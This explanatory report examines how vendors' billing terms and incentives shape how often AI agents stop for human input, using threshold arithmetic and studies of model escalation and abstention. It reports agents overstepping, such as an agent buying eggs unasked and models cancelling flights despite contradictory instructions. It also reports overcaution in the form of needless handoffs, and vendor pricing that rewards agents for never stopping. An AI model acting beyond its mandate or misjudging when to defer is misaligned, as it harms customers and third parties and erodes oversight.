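# How commercial incentives shape how often AI agents stop for a human

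## What it means for an agent to stop, and who decides how often

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act as well as write. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) similarly defines an agent as an AI system whose tools let it run code, call outside software or send messages to other agents. An agent counts as deployed once a business or an individual uses it for real tasks, such as answering a shop's customers or fixing software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 such products. To be included, a product had to make consequential decisions without continuous input from its user, change things through its tools, and cope with instructions that leave details out.

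Most instructions leave details out, so an agent must repeatedly choose between acting on its best guess and bringing in a person. A *stop* is any point at which an agent ceases to act alone and asks, warns, refuses or hands over to a person. The *stopping rate* is how often that happens, measured as a share of cases or, in some settings, per mile for a car or per order for a prescribing system. The company that sells the agent largely determines this rate and has a financial stake in it.

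### The kinds of stop

The mildest stop is a clarifying question. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) gives a customer support example in which someone with two active orders mentions cancelling only one. The agent sends a human a short question with fixed options, and a default applies if no answer arrives within a set time. The agent keeps the task throughout. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) points out that while the agent waits, it can work on the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer. It can also search old records and withdraw the question if the search succeeds. Asking still has a downside in the paper's model, because one person may be supervising several agents, and answering one delays the rest.

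A request for approval comes later, when the agent has an action ready and waits for permission. AARP, the American organisation for older people, reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent asks before it makes a purchase or sends an email. Products differ a lot in how often they ask. In Staufer and colleagues' index of the market at the end of 2025, some coding agents asked before every file edit or command, while some browser agents asked only at risky steps such as logins and payments. Perplexity's browser agent Comet proceeded without asking for approval once the user had started it.

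An agent that refuses a task stops working on it but does not necessarily hand it to anyone else. OpenAI trains the same ChatGPT agent to refuse bank transfers, according to AARP. Fin, a customer service agent sold by the software company Intercom, declines to give personalised medical, legal or financial advice, and the businesses that use it cannot turn this off. Intercom suggests that they route such questions straight to staff. If no staff are online, the customer receives only the refusal.

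When an agent gives a warning, it points out a risk and leaves the decision with whoever already had it. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, includes the case of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) says the company's position is roughly that the model should warn people who are about to do something foolish, and then let them do it.

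The last kind of stop is the handoff, or escalation, in which the agent passes the case to a human worker. Fin hands over immediately when a customer clearly asks for a human or when a rule requires it. When a customer is angry or repeats the same thing across three turns, Fin only offers to hand over, and only once per conversation. The difference is smaller than it looks, because Intercom finds that most customers accept the offer, even when the agent could have resolved the case.

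A vendor's stop rate can miss most stops if it counts only one kind. Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns of its coding agent, Claude Code, and had its own model sort the reasons for stopping. In 35% of stops, Claude Code was offering the user a choice between approaches. It was gathering diagnostic information or test results in 21%, clarifying a vague request in 13%, and asking for approval in 11%.

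### Missed and needless stops

A *missed stop* happens when an agent carries on but should have stopped. AARP describes an early one, in which Operator, an older OpenAI agent, "went rogue" and spent $31 on a dozen eggs. A *needless stop* happens when an agent stops but could safely have carried on.

A support conversation shows how the two are connected. On 5 January, a shopper asks a retailer if she can return headphones that were a Christmas present. The box is open. The retailer accepts returns for 30 days, extends the period over Christmas, and excludes opened earphones for hygiene reasons. The agent reads the policy and drafts a reply approving the return, which has an 80% chance of being right.

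In 100 conversations like this one, what the agent does depends on its *stopping threshold*, the lowest chance of being right at which it will still answer. With the threshold at 75%, the agent answers all 100 shoppers and gets 20 wrong, so there are 20 missed stops and no needless ones. With the threshold at 85%, it hands all 100 to a human, so there are no missed stops and 80 needless ones. If it stopped at random in half of the conversations, there would be 10 missed stops and 40 needless ones on average. These settings exchange one kind of mistake for the other without making the agent any better at its job.

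A better estimate can reduce both missed and needless stops. Suppose the agent also looks up the product in the retailer's catalogue. In 70 of the conversations, the item turns out to be an ordinary pair of over-ear headphones, and "yes" is the right answer 69 times. In the other 30, the item might count as earphones, and "yes" is right only 11 times. If the agent answers the 70 and hands over the 30, it misses 1 stop and makes 11 needless ones, far fewer of each than the agent that stopped at random.

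Besides making better estimates, agents could improve by acting on the evidence they have, which they don't always do. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks with an added obstacle, such as a folder the agent had no permission to change. When only outside help could clear the obstacle, the agents nearly always gathered enough evidence to establish this, but many kept trying anyway. Adding a tool for calling a human made this much less common for most models, but hardly helped one that rarely used the tool. It also led to a few premature handoffs on tasks where the agent would have recovered without help. There was still a tradeoff between stopping too late and stopping too early, but it was much better than the one a simple change of threshold would give.

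Both definitions judge a case by its outcome, so they can misjudge a single decision. An agent that is right 99 times in 100 and never stops will still produce an occasional missed stop, though its threshold may be sensible. Judging a threshold requires many cases and a measure of how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Who can move the rate

The *model developer* trains the underlying model. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues indexed run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so a training choice at one of these companies affects many agents. Anthropic trains its Claude models to ask when a task is ambiguous. It found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but adds that the stops may not come at the right moments. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for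 more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, the firms that build applications direct the model within them, and users direct the work subject to both. As Mowshowitz notes, the revision lets users explicitly override the rule about controlling side effects, which previously only OpenAI could change, though this may change little in practice.

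The *vendor* builds and sells the agent and chooses its defaults. Sometimes it is also the model developer, as OpenAI is for the agents that businesses build inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists human approval as the default for any action that writes or changes data, though the agent's author can change this. One default can control more than one kind of stop. Intercom's *Fin Agent Settings* documents a single switch, on by default, that permits both clarifying questions and handoffs. Turning it off takes one line of code and prevents both. Intercom intends this for channels where a back-and-forth isn't practical.

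Vendors' advice also influences how often agents stop for a human. Intercom's guide to Fin has a section on reducing unnecessary escalations. It warns that broad instructions to escalate lead to fewer resolutions, and recommends clarifying or deflecting first when the agent can still solve the problem. The guide has no matching section on finding cases the agent should have escalated. Klaviyo, a marketing software company with its own support agent, sets a more balanced aim in *How to configure escalation rules*, which is to escalate neither too much nor too little.

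The *deployer* is the business, hospital or operator that buys the agent and offers it to users. It writes the local rules. A shop using Fin can send a human every order above a certain value, every customer it has marked as a VIP, or any situation it describes in plain language. Rules can also vary with staffing. Wang and colleagues cite the restaurant booking company OpenTable, where staff can adjust the agents' escalation thresholds when they are short-handed. A complaint that would normally reach a person could then presumably get an automated reply on a busy day. Deployers also unintentionally affect how often agents stop. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* describes a high rate of abstention as a possible sign of missing tools, gaps in the knowledge base or unclear policies, all of which a deployer may be able to fix.

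How much control the *user* has depends on the product. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for newcomers, so some of them had probably replaced approving each action with interrupting the agent. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar form of control for its always-on agents, whose users can set custom rules for what an agent may do. A shopper in a support chat can do little more than ask for a human.

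*Third parties*, such as someone who receives an email an agent should not have sent or a pedestrian in front of an automated car, have no setting that controls how often an agent stops. They can turn to the law, and some businesses can also shut agents out. Staufer and colleagues record that Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

An observed stopping rate rarely reflects one party's choices alone. Staufer and colleagues call the deployed business agent a "joint product" of platform and customer, in which neither fully controls or sees what the other contributed. A buyer judging a vendor therefore needs both the rate under the vendor's defaults and the rate with the buyer's own rules switched on.

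### Four pressures on the vendor

The vendor's choices deserve the closest look, because its defaults reach every deployer that leaves them alone. Four commercial pressures bear on them.

- Price: a vendor that earns money only when its agent finishes a case (billing rules vary) loses that money when the case goes to a human.
- Completion measures: vendors advertise the share of tasks their agents complete, and a stop usually counts against that share.
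- Departing users: people may abandon an agent that keeps interrupting them, and they may also abandon one that makes costly mistakes.
- Liability: a vendor that has to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to make it stop more, and one that can leave the loss with others does not.

The first two push towards fewer stops. Liability pushes towards more stops when it falls on the vendor, and the loss of users can push in either direction.

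### Three fields with long records

General-purpose agents are too new to have much of a history, but customer service, automated driving and clinical alerts have years of records on systems that must decide when to involve a person. Support departments count escalations. California made companies testing self-driving cars report *disengagements*, meaning switches from automated to human driving. Hospitals can log how often clinicians dismiss warnings from prescribing software.

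The three are not the same situation, though.

| | Customer service | Automated driving | Clinical alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is acting before the stop | The agent | The driving system, often with a person watching | The clinician |
| What a stop does | Passes the case to a worker | Passes control to a person, or halts the car | Interrupts the clinician |
| Time the person has | Minutes to days | Sometimes seconds | Usually as long as the order takes |
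| After a missed stop | A wrong answer stands, often unnoticed | A crash is possible | The clinician's own decision stands |
| Usual unit | Conversation | Mile | Order or alert |

The clinical column differs most because an alert interrupts a human who is already in charge. If the software stays silent, a trained person is still making the decision, but when a support agent carries on without stopping, no person is. With equal stakes, a missed stop is therefore probably worse in a support chat than on a ward. Clinicians also see alerts from the same system all day, while a shopper may use a support agent once a year, so what hospitals have learned about alert fatigue applies better to staff who approve an agent's actions than to customers. In driving, a test driver can take the wheel unprompted, so a count of disengagements can mix the system's stops with the human's. For these reasons, a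 good rate in one field is not a suitable target for another, but knowledge of how such counts mislead, and of how people have found and removed needless stops, can carry over.

The arithmetic is easiest in customer service, so this example returns to the retailer, with illustrative prices. Each conversation that reaches a human worker costs $6 to handle, and each wrong answer does $40 of harm. The vendor earns $1 per *resolution*, a case that counts as solved under the contract. It still bills for 60% of the wrong answers, because those customers don't reply and their cases therefore count as solved.

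If the agent answers all 100 headphone questions, its 20 wrong answers do $800 of harm. Handing over all 100 costs $600, so at 80% accuracy it is cheaper to stop. The vendor, however, bills $92 when the agent answers everything (for the 80 right answers and 12 of the wrong ones) and nothing when it hands everything over. The agent that checks the catalogue first costs the retailer and its customers far less, $220 for one wrong answer and 30 handoffs, but it earns the vendor about $70.

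## Working out how often an agent should stop

When the agent has an 80% chance of being right, the retailer is better off handing the headphone questions to a human. If that chance rose to 90%, 100 conversations would produce 10 wrong answers and $400 of harm. Having a human handle them would still cost $600, so the agent should answer. The right threshold is the chance of being right at which the two costs are equal.

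### The break-even point

Let C be the cost of bringing in a human, H the harm that a wrong action does, and p the agent's chance of being right. An agent that acts does harm H with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × H on average. Stopping costs C, whatever the agent would have answered. Stopping is therefore cheaper when C is less than (1 − p) × H. Dividing by H and rearranging gives the rule:

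Stop when p < 1 − C/H.

For the retailer, C/H is 6/40, or 0.15, so the agent should stop when its chance of being right is below 85%. If a wrong answer did only $10 of harm, the threshold would fall to 40%, and the agent should often answer even when it is probably wrong. With $4,000 of harm, the threshold would be 99.85%. If the harm were below $6, a handoff would always cost more than the harm it could prevent.

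C also depends on the kind of stop. If a clarifying question takes 50 cents' worth of the shopper's time and reliably settles the matter, the threshold for asking it is 98.75%. So an agent can sensibly ask many short questions and hand over few cases.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) calls the general version of this rule the Chow threshold, after C. K. Chow, who wrote about the tradeoff between errors and rejections in 1970. The threshold is the difference in payoff between abstaining and being wrong, divided by the difference between being right and being wrong. The retailer's payoffs are 0 for a right answer, −40 for a wrong answer and −6 for an abstention, so the threshold is 34/40, or 85% again. The general version is useful when a right answer from the agent has extra value. If shoppers value an instant answer at $2 more than the same answer from a human later, the threshold drops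 to 34/42, or about 81%.

The simple rule also assumes that the human is always right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops this assumption and gets a threshold of q − C/H, where q is the human's chance of being right. If the retailer's workers got 5% of cases wrong, its threshold would be 80%. The headphone questions are right at that threshold, so it would make no difference whether the agent or a worker answered them. The examples below assume that workers are always right.

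### From a threshold to a stopping rate

A threshold of 85% doesn't mean that the agent should stop in 15% of cases, or in any other fixed share. The rate depends on how many cases fall below the threshold. Suppose the retailer gets four kinds of question, in different proportions before and after Christmas:

| Question | Chance the agent is right | Average harm if it answers | Cheaper choice | November, per 1,000 | January, per 1,000 |
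|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my order? | 99% | $0.40 | Answer | 600 | 300 |
| Ordinary return | 95% | $2 | Answer | 200 | 250 |
| Return under an exception | 80% | $8 | Stop | 150 | 350 |
| Disputed charge | 35% | $26 | Stop | 50 | 100 |
| Stopping rate | | | | 20% | 45% |

The same agent with the same threshold should stop more than twice as often in January as in November. Holding it to November's 20% would make it answer 250 exception questions it should hand over, and raise January's total cost from $3,320 to $3,820. With H at $10, the right rates would be 5% in November and 10% in January. With H at $4,000, the agent should hand over everything.

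About 70% of the handoffs in this table are needless stops, because the agent would have been right. They aren't a fault in the threshold, because at these prices it is worth handing over five exception questions to catch the one wrong answer among them. A vendor that points to a high share of needless stops therefore hasn't yet shown that its agent stops too often.

The mix also depends on how well the agent can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, tested this in content moderation, where a language model labels posts and videos and passes doubtful ones to a reviewer. They trained a small separate model to predict when each language model was wrong. With the same two costs throughout, the share of items sent to reviewers still ranged from 16% to 26% on a set of texts, depending on the language model, and from 5% to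 27% on a set of videos. Every model had the same number of errors to catch within each set, so differences in error rates can't explain much of this spread. For GPT-4o mini on the texts, the best simple confidence measure sent 331 items to reviewers, while the separate predictor sent 148 and had a lower total cost.

### The thresholds that models use by default

A language model has no built-in knowledge of what a retailer's mistakes cost, but it still stops for a human at some point. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured where that point lies for a smaller and a larger model from each of four families: Mistral Small 24B and Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, and two Qwen3.5 models. Mixtral 8x7B is the oldest, from December 2023. The GPT-5 models came out in August 2025 and the Qwen3.5 models, the newest, in early 2026. None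 is a leading model now, so the method will probably stay useful longer than the individual scores.

The tasks came from large records of human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher. (A fifth set, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a side check. The models escalated at least 68% of those.)

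Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then made its prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the hints to plot how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy. They defined each model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which a fitted line crossed 50% escalation.

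All eight models escalated less as accuracy rose, but their thresholds were very far apart:

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | about 55% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line would still be above 50% escalation at perfect accuracy. Under the formula, a threshold of 53% makes sense if a mistake costs about twice as much as a handoff, and one of 92% if it costs about 12 times as much. This part of the test gave the models no costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a retailer that swapped GPT-5-nano for GPT-5-mini, released by the same company in the same month, would go from an agent that hands over too much to one that answers every headphone question. Model size didn't predict caution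 either, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious.

The agent's estimate of its own accuracy matters as much as its threshold. If an agent overestimates its chance of being right by 10 points, an 85% threshold works like a 75% one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). An average can hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy was 80% overall, close to its actual 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one group of loan cases and 27 points too high in one group of Wikipedia comments.

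They then tried to correct the thresholds. They set the cost of a mistake at four times the cost of escalating, which makes the right threshold 75%, and counted how often two of the models made the cheaper choice:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stating the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason at length. Reasoning at length without the stated costs didn't help, because the model predicted better but also escalated less.

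Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, worked best. The examples for Qwen3.5-9B showed how to read the accuracy from the hint, work out the error rate and multiply it by the cost. The model then made the right choice in nearly every case, including on the film data, which it had not seen in training. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the 4-to-1 cost ratio it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned the arithmetic but not how to judge its own accuracy, and a deployed agent will rarely get a reliable hint. The tasks also had only two possible answers and known, fixed costs.

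Other tests suggest that models respond weakly to stakes when they have to judge their own accuracy. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 11 leading models answered maths, medical and science questions under a stated penalty for wrong answers. They almost never abstained, even as the penalty rose from 1 to 100. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found the same pattern, and telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

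Models show a similar weakness on tasks with real actions. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on pairs of tasks that differed in one detail. In one version the agent should act, and in the other that detail made acting a mistake. The models were right 80.6% of the time when they should act and 59.1% when they should stop. They were no more likely to refuse when the task would change something, such as sending an email, than when it only called for a report. Seven of the models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

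Somewhat newer models have not clearly fixed this. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 models on 15,000 questions, each with its own penalty for a wrong answer. Half of the questions had no proper answer, so the model should have declined or asked for clarification. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions, compared with 61% for GPT-5, but it declined only 62% of the others, compared with 80%, and its overall score was slightly lower. Turning on reasoning made all four models tested this way better at answering and worse at declining.

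A deployer therefore can't rely on describing costs in the agent's instructions. It needs to test the agent on its own cases, and where mistakes are expensive, it can put the threshold in separate software, as Bachar and colleagues did.

### When the human is busy

So far a handoff has cost $6 no matter how many shoppers are waiting. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, criticise this assumption, which is common in research on when a model should defer to a person. A team of experts can only handle so many cases an hour, so each new case also delays everyone behind it. Wang and Rachev call the cost of that delay the shadow price of capacity and add it to the direct cost of the review. If one more handoff on a busy afternoon causes $4 of extra waiting, C rises to $10, the threshold falls to 75%, and the agent should answer the headphone questions itself.

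In their model, the agent should therefore escalate less as the backlog grows. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) reaches a similar rule, in which an agent with a given confidence defers only while the queue is below a certain length. This gives some support to OpenTable's practice of letting staff adjust thresholds when they are short-handed. It doesn't justify keeping a team permanently short-handed, because if delays add $4 to every handoff all year, hiring may well be cheaper than accepting more wrong answers. Wang and Rachev also show that the agent should escalate more when it becomes less reliable, as it might after a change in the returns policy. The backlog can grow at the same time as the agent becomes less reliable, and beyond a certain volume of work no threshold can both keep errors acceptable and stop the queue from growing forever.

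The agent often has options besides acting or stopping. In the model by Wang and colleagues, it can also search old records for the information it lacks, or do other work. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records hold the answer, so an agent with no other work left needs to track only the number of failed searches. It keeps searching until that number reaches a threshold, then asks a human.

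In one of their examples, there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and if it is there, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. The first search therefore has a 30% chance of succeeding. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. A person is available half the time, and waiting costs 1 unit per period. If interrupting that person costs 1.5 units or less, the agent should ask at once. If it costs 3 units, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if it costs 8, after three. If the agent has already asked a question and the person is away, it should keep searching until five searches have failed.

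An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner, because it can do that work while it waits, whereas searching for the answer would take time away from it. In another example, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one more unit of such work. A low rate of questions is therefore not a reliable sign of a good agent.

Wang and colleagues also tested a policy that takes into account the delay each question causes other agents. The agents ran on GPT-6.1 Sol and chose suppliers for a scripted manager. When the manager was available only a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the policy saved 11% on average over one that ignored the delay. It asked 3 questions per group of four tasks instead of 4. There were only ten groups, and the savings varied widely among them. The savings vanished when the manager was always available and searches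 were expensive. Because the agents in this model never act on a guess, the policy helps decide when to ask a question, but deciding whether to risk a mistake still requires the threshold.

An agent's chance of success can also change as it works. In Shaikh's *Bayesian self-escalation*, a weaker model updates an initial estimate of its chance of success with each sign of certainty or uncertainty in its own output, and hands the task to a stronger model once the estimate falls too low. Waiting a little before handing over can be worthwhile because it provides more evidence. In a small coding test, the weaker model handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through. Accuracy rose from 62% to 75% for about the same computing effort. This gain may not carry over to agents that hand tasks to a person.

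Shaikh's main result is that accurate estimates matter more than a refined stopping rule. He simulated an agent as a growing share of its failures looked like successes. When that share reached 30%, accuracy had fallen from 95% to 86%, and escalations from 47% to 37% of cases. A falling escalation rate can therefore mean either that an agent has improved or that it is detecting fewer of its mistakes.

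### Whose costs belong in the sum

The formula gives the cheapest threshold for whoever's costs go into it. Suppose that of the $40 harm from a wrong answer, the retailer bears $15 in lost future business, and the shopper bears $25 in postage, wasted time and headphones she can't return after all. A retailer that counted only its $15 would set the threshold at 60% and let the agent answer all 100 headphone questions. It would lose $300 instead of paying $600 for human handling, and its customers would lose $500. The vendor's calculation would differ again because it depends on what the vendor earns and pays.

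Published models often count only the part of an error's cost that falls on the firm. Wang and Rachev describe that cost as financial liability, regulatory penalties or damage to reputation. Bachar and colleagues estimate it from the business lost when customers leave over undetected errors, so harm to a viewer counts only if it drives a customer away. On their estimate, a review costs about 64% as much as a mistake. The formula would then justify trusting the model whenever it had more than a 36% chance of being right, on material that includes self-harm and violence.

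H has to include the losses of customers and third parties if it is used to judge whether an agent stops often enough for everyone it affects. Someone outside the conversation can suffer the largest loss, for example if the agent gives a woman's new address to a former partner who claims to be collecting her parcel. But if the retailer honours a mistaken promise and refunds the shopper, she gains what it loses, so H should include the unsaleable headphones and the postage but not the refund.

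The same principle applies to C. Customers bear most of the cost of a long queue, and their waiting time belongs in C even if the retailer never pays for it. Counting everyone's costs can therefore lower the threshold as well as raise it. (Frequent interruptions can also wear down the attention of the people who handle them, which a fixed C leaves out.)

H is hard to estimate, but some questions clearly deserve a higher figure than others. Lei and colleagues gave language models four questions at a time and had them pick the ones where a failure would have the greatest and the least consequences. They turned the choices into a scale and checked part of it against human judgements. A retailer could have staff and customers rank its own kinds of question this way, then attach dollar figures to a few of them.

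The figures can be fairly rough. If the harm from a wrong answer is between $25 and $60, the retailer's threshold is between 76% and 90%. Of the four kinds of question in the retailer's table, only returns under an exception fall within that range. The agent should answer order queries and ordinary returns, and hand over disputed charges, wherever in that range the threshold lies.

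## Finding out what the vendor is paid for

The retailer's 85% threshold balances $40 of harm against a $6 handoff. The vendor normally pays neither and collects a fee, so its best threshold depends on which events it charges for. A buyer can often work this out from the price terms alone.

### The vendor's rule

Let F be the fee per resolution, s the share of wrong answers that the vendor still bills, and p, as before, the agent's chance of being right. A handoff earns nothing. If the agent answers, it is right with probability p and the vendor collects F. It is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the vendor then collects F in a share s of those cases. On average, answering earns

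F × (p + s(1 − p)).

For a headphone question, this is $1 × (0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 92 cents. No part of the expression can be negative, so answering never earns less than a handoff. A vendor that bears no other cost therefore gains if its agent never stops. It would even want the agent to answer questions about disputed charges, which it gets right only 35% of the time. On average, each of those answers earns the vendor 74 cents and does $26 of harm.

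Applying the rule to the retailer's January questions shows how far the two interests diverge. With the 85% threshold, the agent hands over 450 of every 1,000 conversations and the vendor bills about $544. If the agent answers everything, the vendor bills about $940, a gain of $396, but the cost to the retailer and its customers, excluding the fee, rises by $2,700, from $3,320 to $6,020.

Stricter billing closes only a little of this gap. If the vendor could never bill a wrong answer, so that s is zero, it would still collect about $850 by answering everything and $535 by stopping at the right threshold, a difference of $315. Most of the gap comes from handing over questions the agent would have answered correctly. Of 100 exception questions that the agent should hand over, it would have got 80 right, and the vendor loses a dollar on each of those.

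The share of wrong answers the vendor bills for, s, does change how much it gains from accuracy. Turning a wrong answer into a right one earns the vendor F × (1 − s), which is 40 cents when it bills 60% of wrong answers and $1 when it bills none. The same improvement is worth $40 to the retailer and its customers.

The rule also assumes that answering costs the vendor nothing extra, but computing costs money. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, report that Intercom launched Fin at $0.99 per resolution while expecting each one to cost $1.21. Such costs can give the vendor a reason to have the agent stop more often, but mainly if it stops early. Once an agent has read the question, searched the policy and drafted a reply, the vendor has already paid for most of the computing, so a handoff saves very little. If answering costs k more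 than handing over, the vendor's threshold is (k/F − s)/(1 − s). With k at 20 cents and s at zero, the vendor would want the agent to stop below 20%. With s at 60%, the threshold is negative, so the vendor would still never want it to stop.

Departing users and liability can still give the vendor a reason to stop.

### What Fin's terms reward

Intercom publishes its billing terms for Fin in enough detail to apply the rule line by line. It charges at most once per conversation. As of late November 2026, the main terms were these:

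| What happens | Charge | What the term rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Fin answers and the customer confirms that it helped | $0.99 | Good answers |
| Fin answers and the customer goes quiet | $0.99 | Any answer that ends the conversation |
| A frustrated customer leaves without asking for more help | $0.99 | Failing to notice frustration |
| Fin notices the frustration and hands over | None | Nothing |
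| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies | None | Guessing instead of asking |
| The customer asks for a human after an answer, then goes quiet while Fin collects details | $0.99 | Extra steps before a handoff |
| Fin hands over by default or under a general escalation rule | None | Carrying on |
| Fin completes a Procedure that ends in a handoff | $0.99 | Handoffs that the deployer planned |
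| On the phone, the caller hangs up or the line drops after one answer | $1.99 | Answering early in the call |

For businesses that use Fin with another company's helpdesk software, the terms require 24 hours of customer silence after the last answer. Silence doesn't necessarily mean the customer is satisfied, but Intercom reverses the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. The wording covers only the same conversation, so the charge presumably stands if the customer phones or starts a new chat instead.

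A worker who steps in doesn't cancel the charge either, unless the customer has asked for more help. Intercom told buyers the opposite at a product event in May 2025 and then withdrew the statement. The correction appears in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), a forum thread by a buyer who had checked the 16 tickets that Fin marked as resolved in four weeks and found that 9 were not solved. This is a tiny sample from one business, but it shows how a buyer can pay twice for one case, once for the agent's failed answer and again for the worker who fixes it.

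The retailer pays nothing when a shopper ignores a clarifying question, so asking is riskier for the vendor than guessing. A guess at the headphone question earns the vendor 92 cents on average. If the agent first asks what kind of headphones they are and then always answers correctly, the vendor earns $1 for each shopper who replies and nothing for the rest. Asking therefore earns more than guessing only if fewer than 8% of shoppers leave without replying. For the retailer and the shopper, the question costs 50 cents and avoids $8 of expected harm.

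Asking for a human normally cancels the charge. The exception in the table applies when the deployer has set Fin to collect more information before a handoff. If a shopper gets an answer, asks for a person, and then gives up when Fin asks for her order number, the conversation counts as a resolution. The terms for other helpdesks do not list this exception.

Intercom charges for a phone call if the caller asks a question, receives at least one answer based on the deployer's content, and is then disconnected for any reason, even without choosing to hang up. Someone cut off in a chat can return to the same conversation and undo the charge, but a caller who rings back starts a new call. Intercom doesn't charge for callers who ask for a person or give up during a transfer.

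These terms show what Intercom would gain from each event, but not how it behaves. Detecting frustration costs Intercom 99 cents whenever the customer would otherwise have left quietly. Fin still does it by default, and Intercom advises deployers to add their own rules for it, so Intercom must care about more than this month's bill.

The charge for Procedures is newer. A Procedure is a sequence of steps that the deployer writes for a type of case, such as looking up an order, checking a payment and passing the result to a worker. Until the change it announced in March 2026 in *From resolutions to outcomes*, Intercom charged for service conversations only when no human took part. It now charges for *outcomes*, which include resolutions and completed Procedures that end in a handoff. Intercom argues that some work, such as subscription changes and disputed transactions, should end with a person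 because the customer's policies require it, and that Fin has still done useful work by then.

The new charge corrects a problem with the old fee. If a retailer wanted a person to confirm every large refund, Intercom earned nothing for the preparation and had a reason to favour full automation. A Procedure handoff now always earns the full fee, so it is worth at least as much to Intercom as any answer. But the new charge covers only handoffs that the deployer planned in advance. Intercom still earns nothing when Fin hands over because of low confidence in an answer, and the 85% threshold concerns those handoffs.

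Under the new term, a handoff to the same worker costs 99 cents if it is written into a Procedure and nothing if it is made under a general escalation rule. The Procedure may be worth the money if it saves the worker several minutes of looking things up. If it only passes the case along, the deployer should use a general rule instead.

Fin's sales terms favour handoffs much more strongly. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin decides that a prospective buyer meets the deployer's criteria and books a call with the sales team or starts a trial. It charges $0.99 when Fin turns the person away or sends them to sign up alone. Intercom can therefore earn ten times as much from a mistaken handoff to a salesperson as from a correct refusal. The deployer writes the criteria, which limits the effect of this incentive, but the same agent still faces opposite pressures in sales and in support.

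### Stricter definitions of a result

Zendesk, another large customer service company, uses a more demanding test. According to *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90%* (Tutova, 2026), it bills for a resolution only if the conversation stays closed for 72 hours and an AI evaluation confirms that the agent dealt with the problem. It doesn't charge for escalations or for cases that fail the check. It charges $1.50 for each resolution that a customer commits to in advance and $2 for each additional one.

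A longer silence and a second check should both reduce s, but neither can bring it to zero. A shopper who is wrongly told she can return her headphones may not find out until the parcel comes back a week later. If the AI evaluation relies on the same ambiguous policy as the agent, it may well approve the mistake.

A higher price for verified resolutions gives a vendor more reason both to make its agent accurate and to have it carry on without a human. If the checks work perfectly, which is a generous assumption, correcting a wrong answer would earn Zendesk its full price of $1.50. It would earn Intercom about 40 cents, based on Fin's price of $0.99 and the retailer's figure of 60%. Zendesk would therefore have a much stronger reason to make its agent accurate. But it would also lose more each time the agent stopped for a human, because answering a headphone question would earn Zendesk $1.20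 on average and Intercom 91 cents.

The definitions also affect which product is cheaper per right answer. On the headphone questions, Intercom would bill 92 conversations to deliver 80 right answers, or $1.14 each. On disputed charges, it would bill 74 to deliver 35, or $2.09 each. Zendesk's price would be $1.50 in both cases. A buyer with easy questions would therefore pay less under Intercom's looser definition, while a buyer with hard ones would pay more, even before counting any harm.

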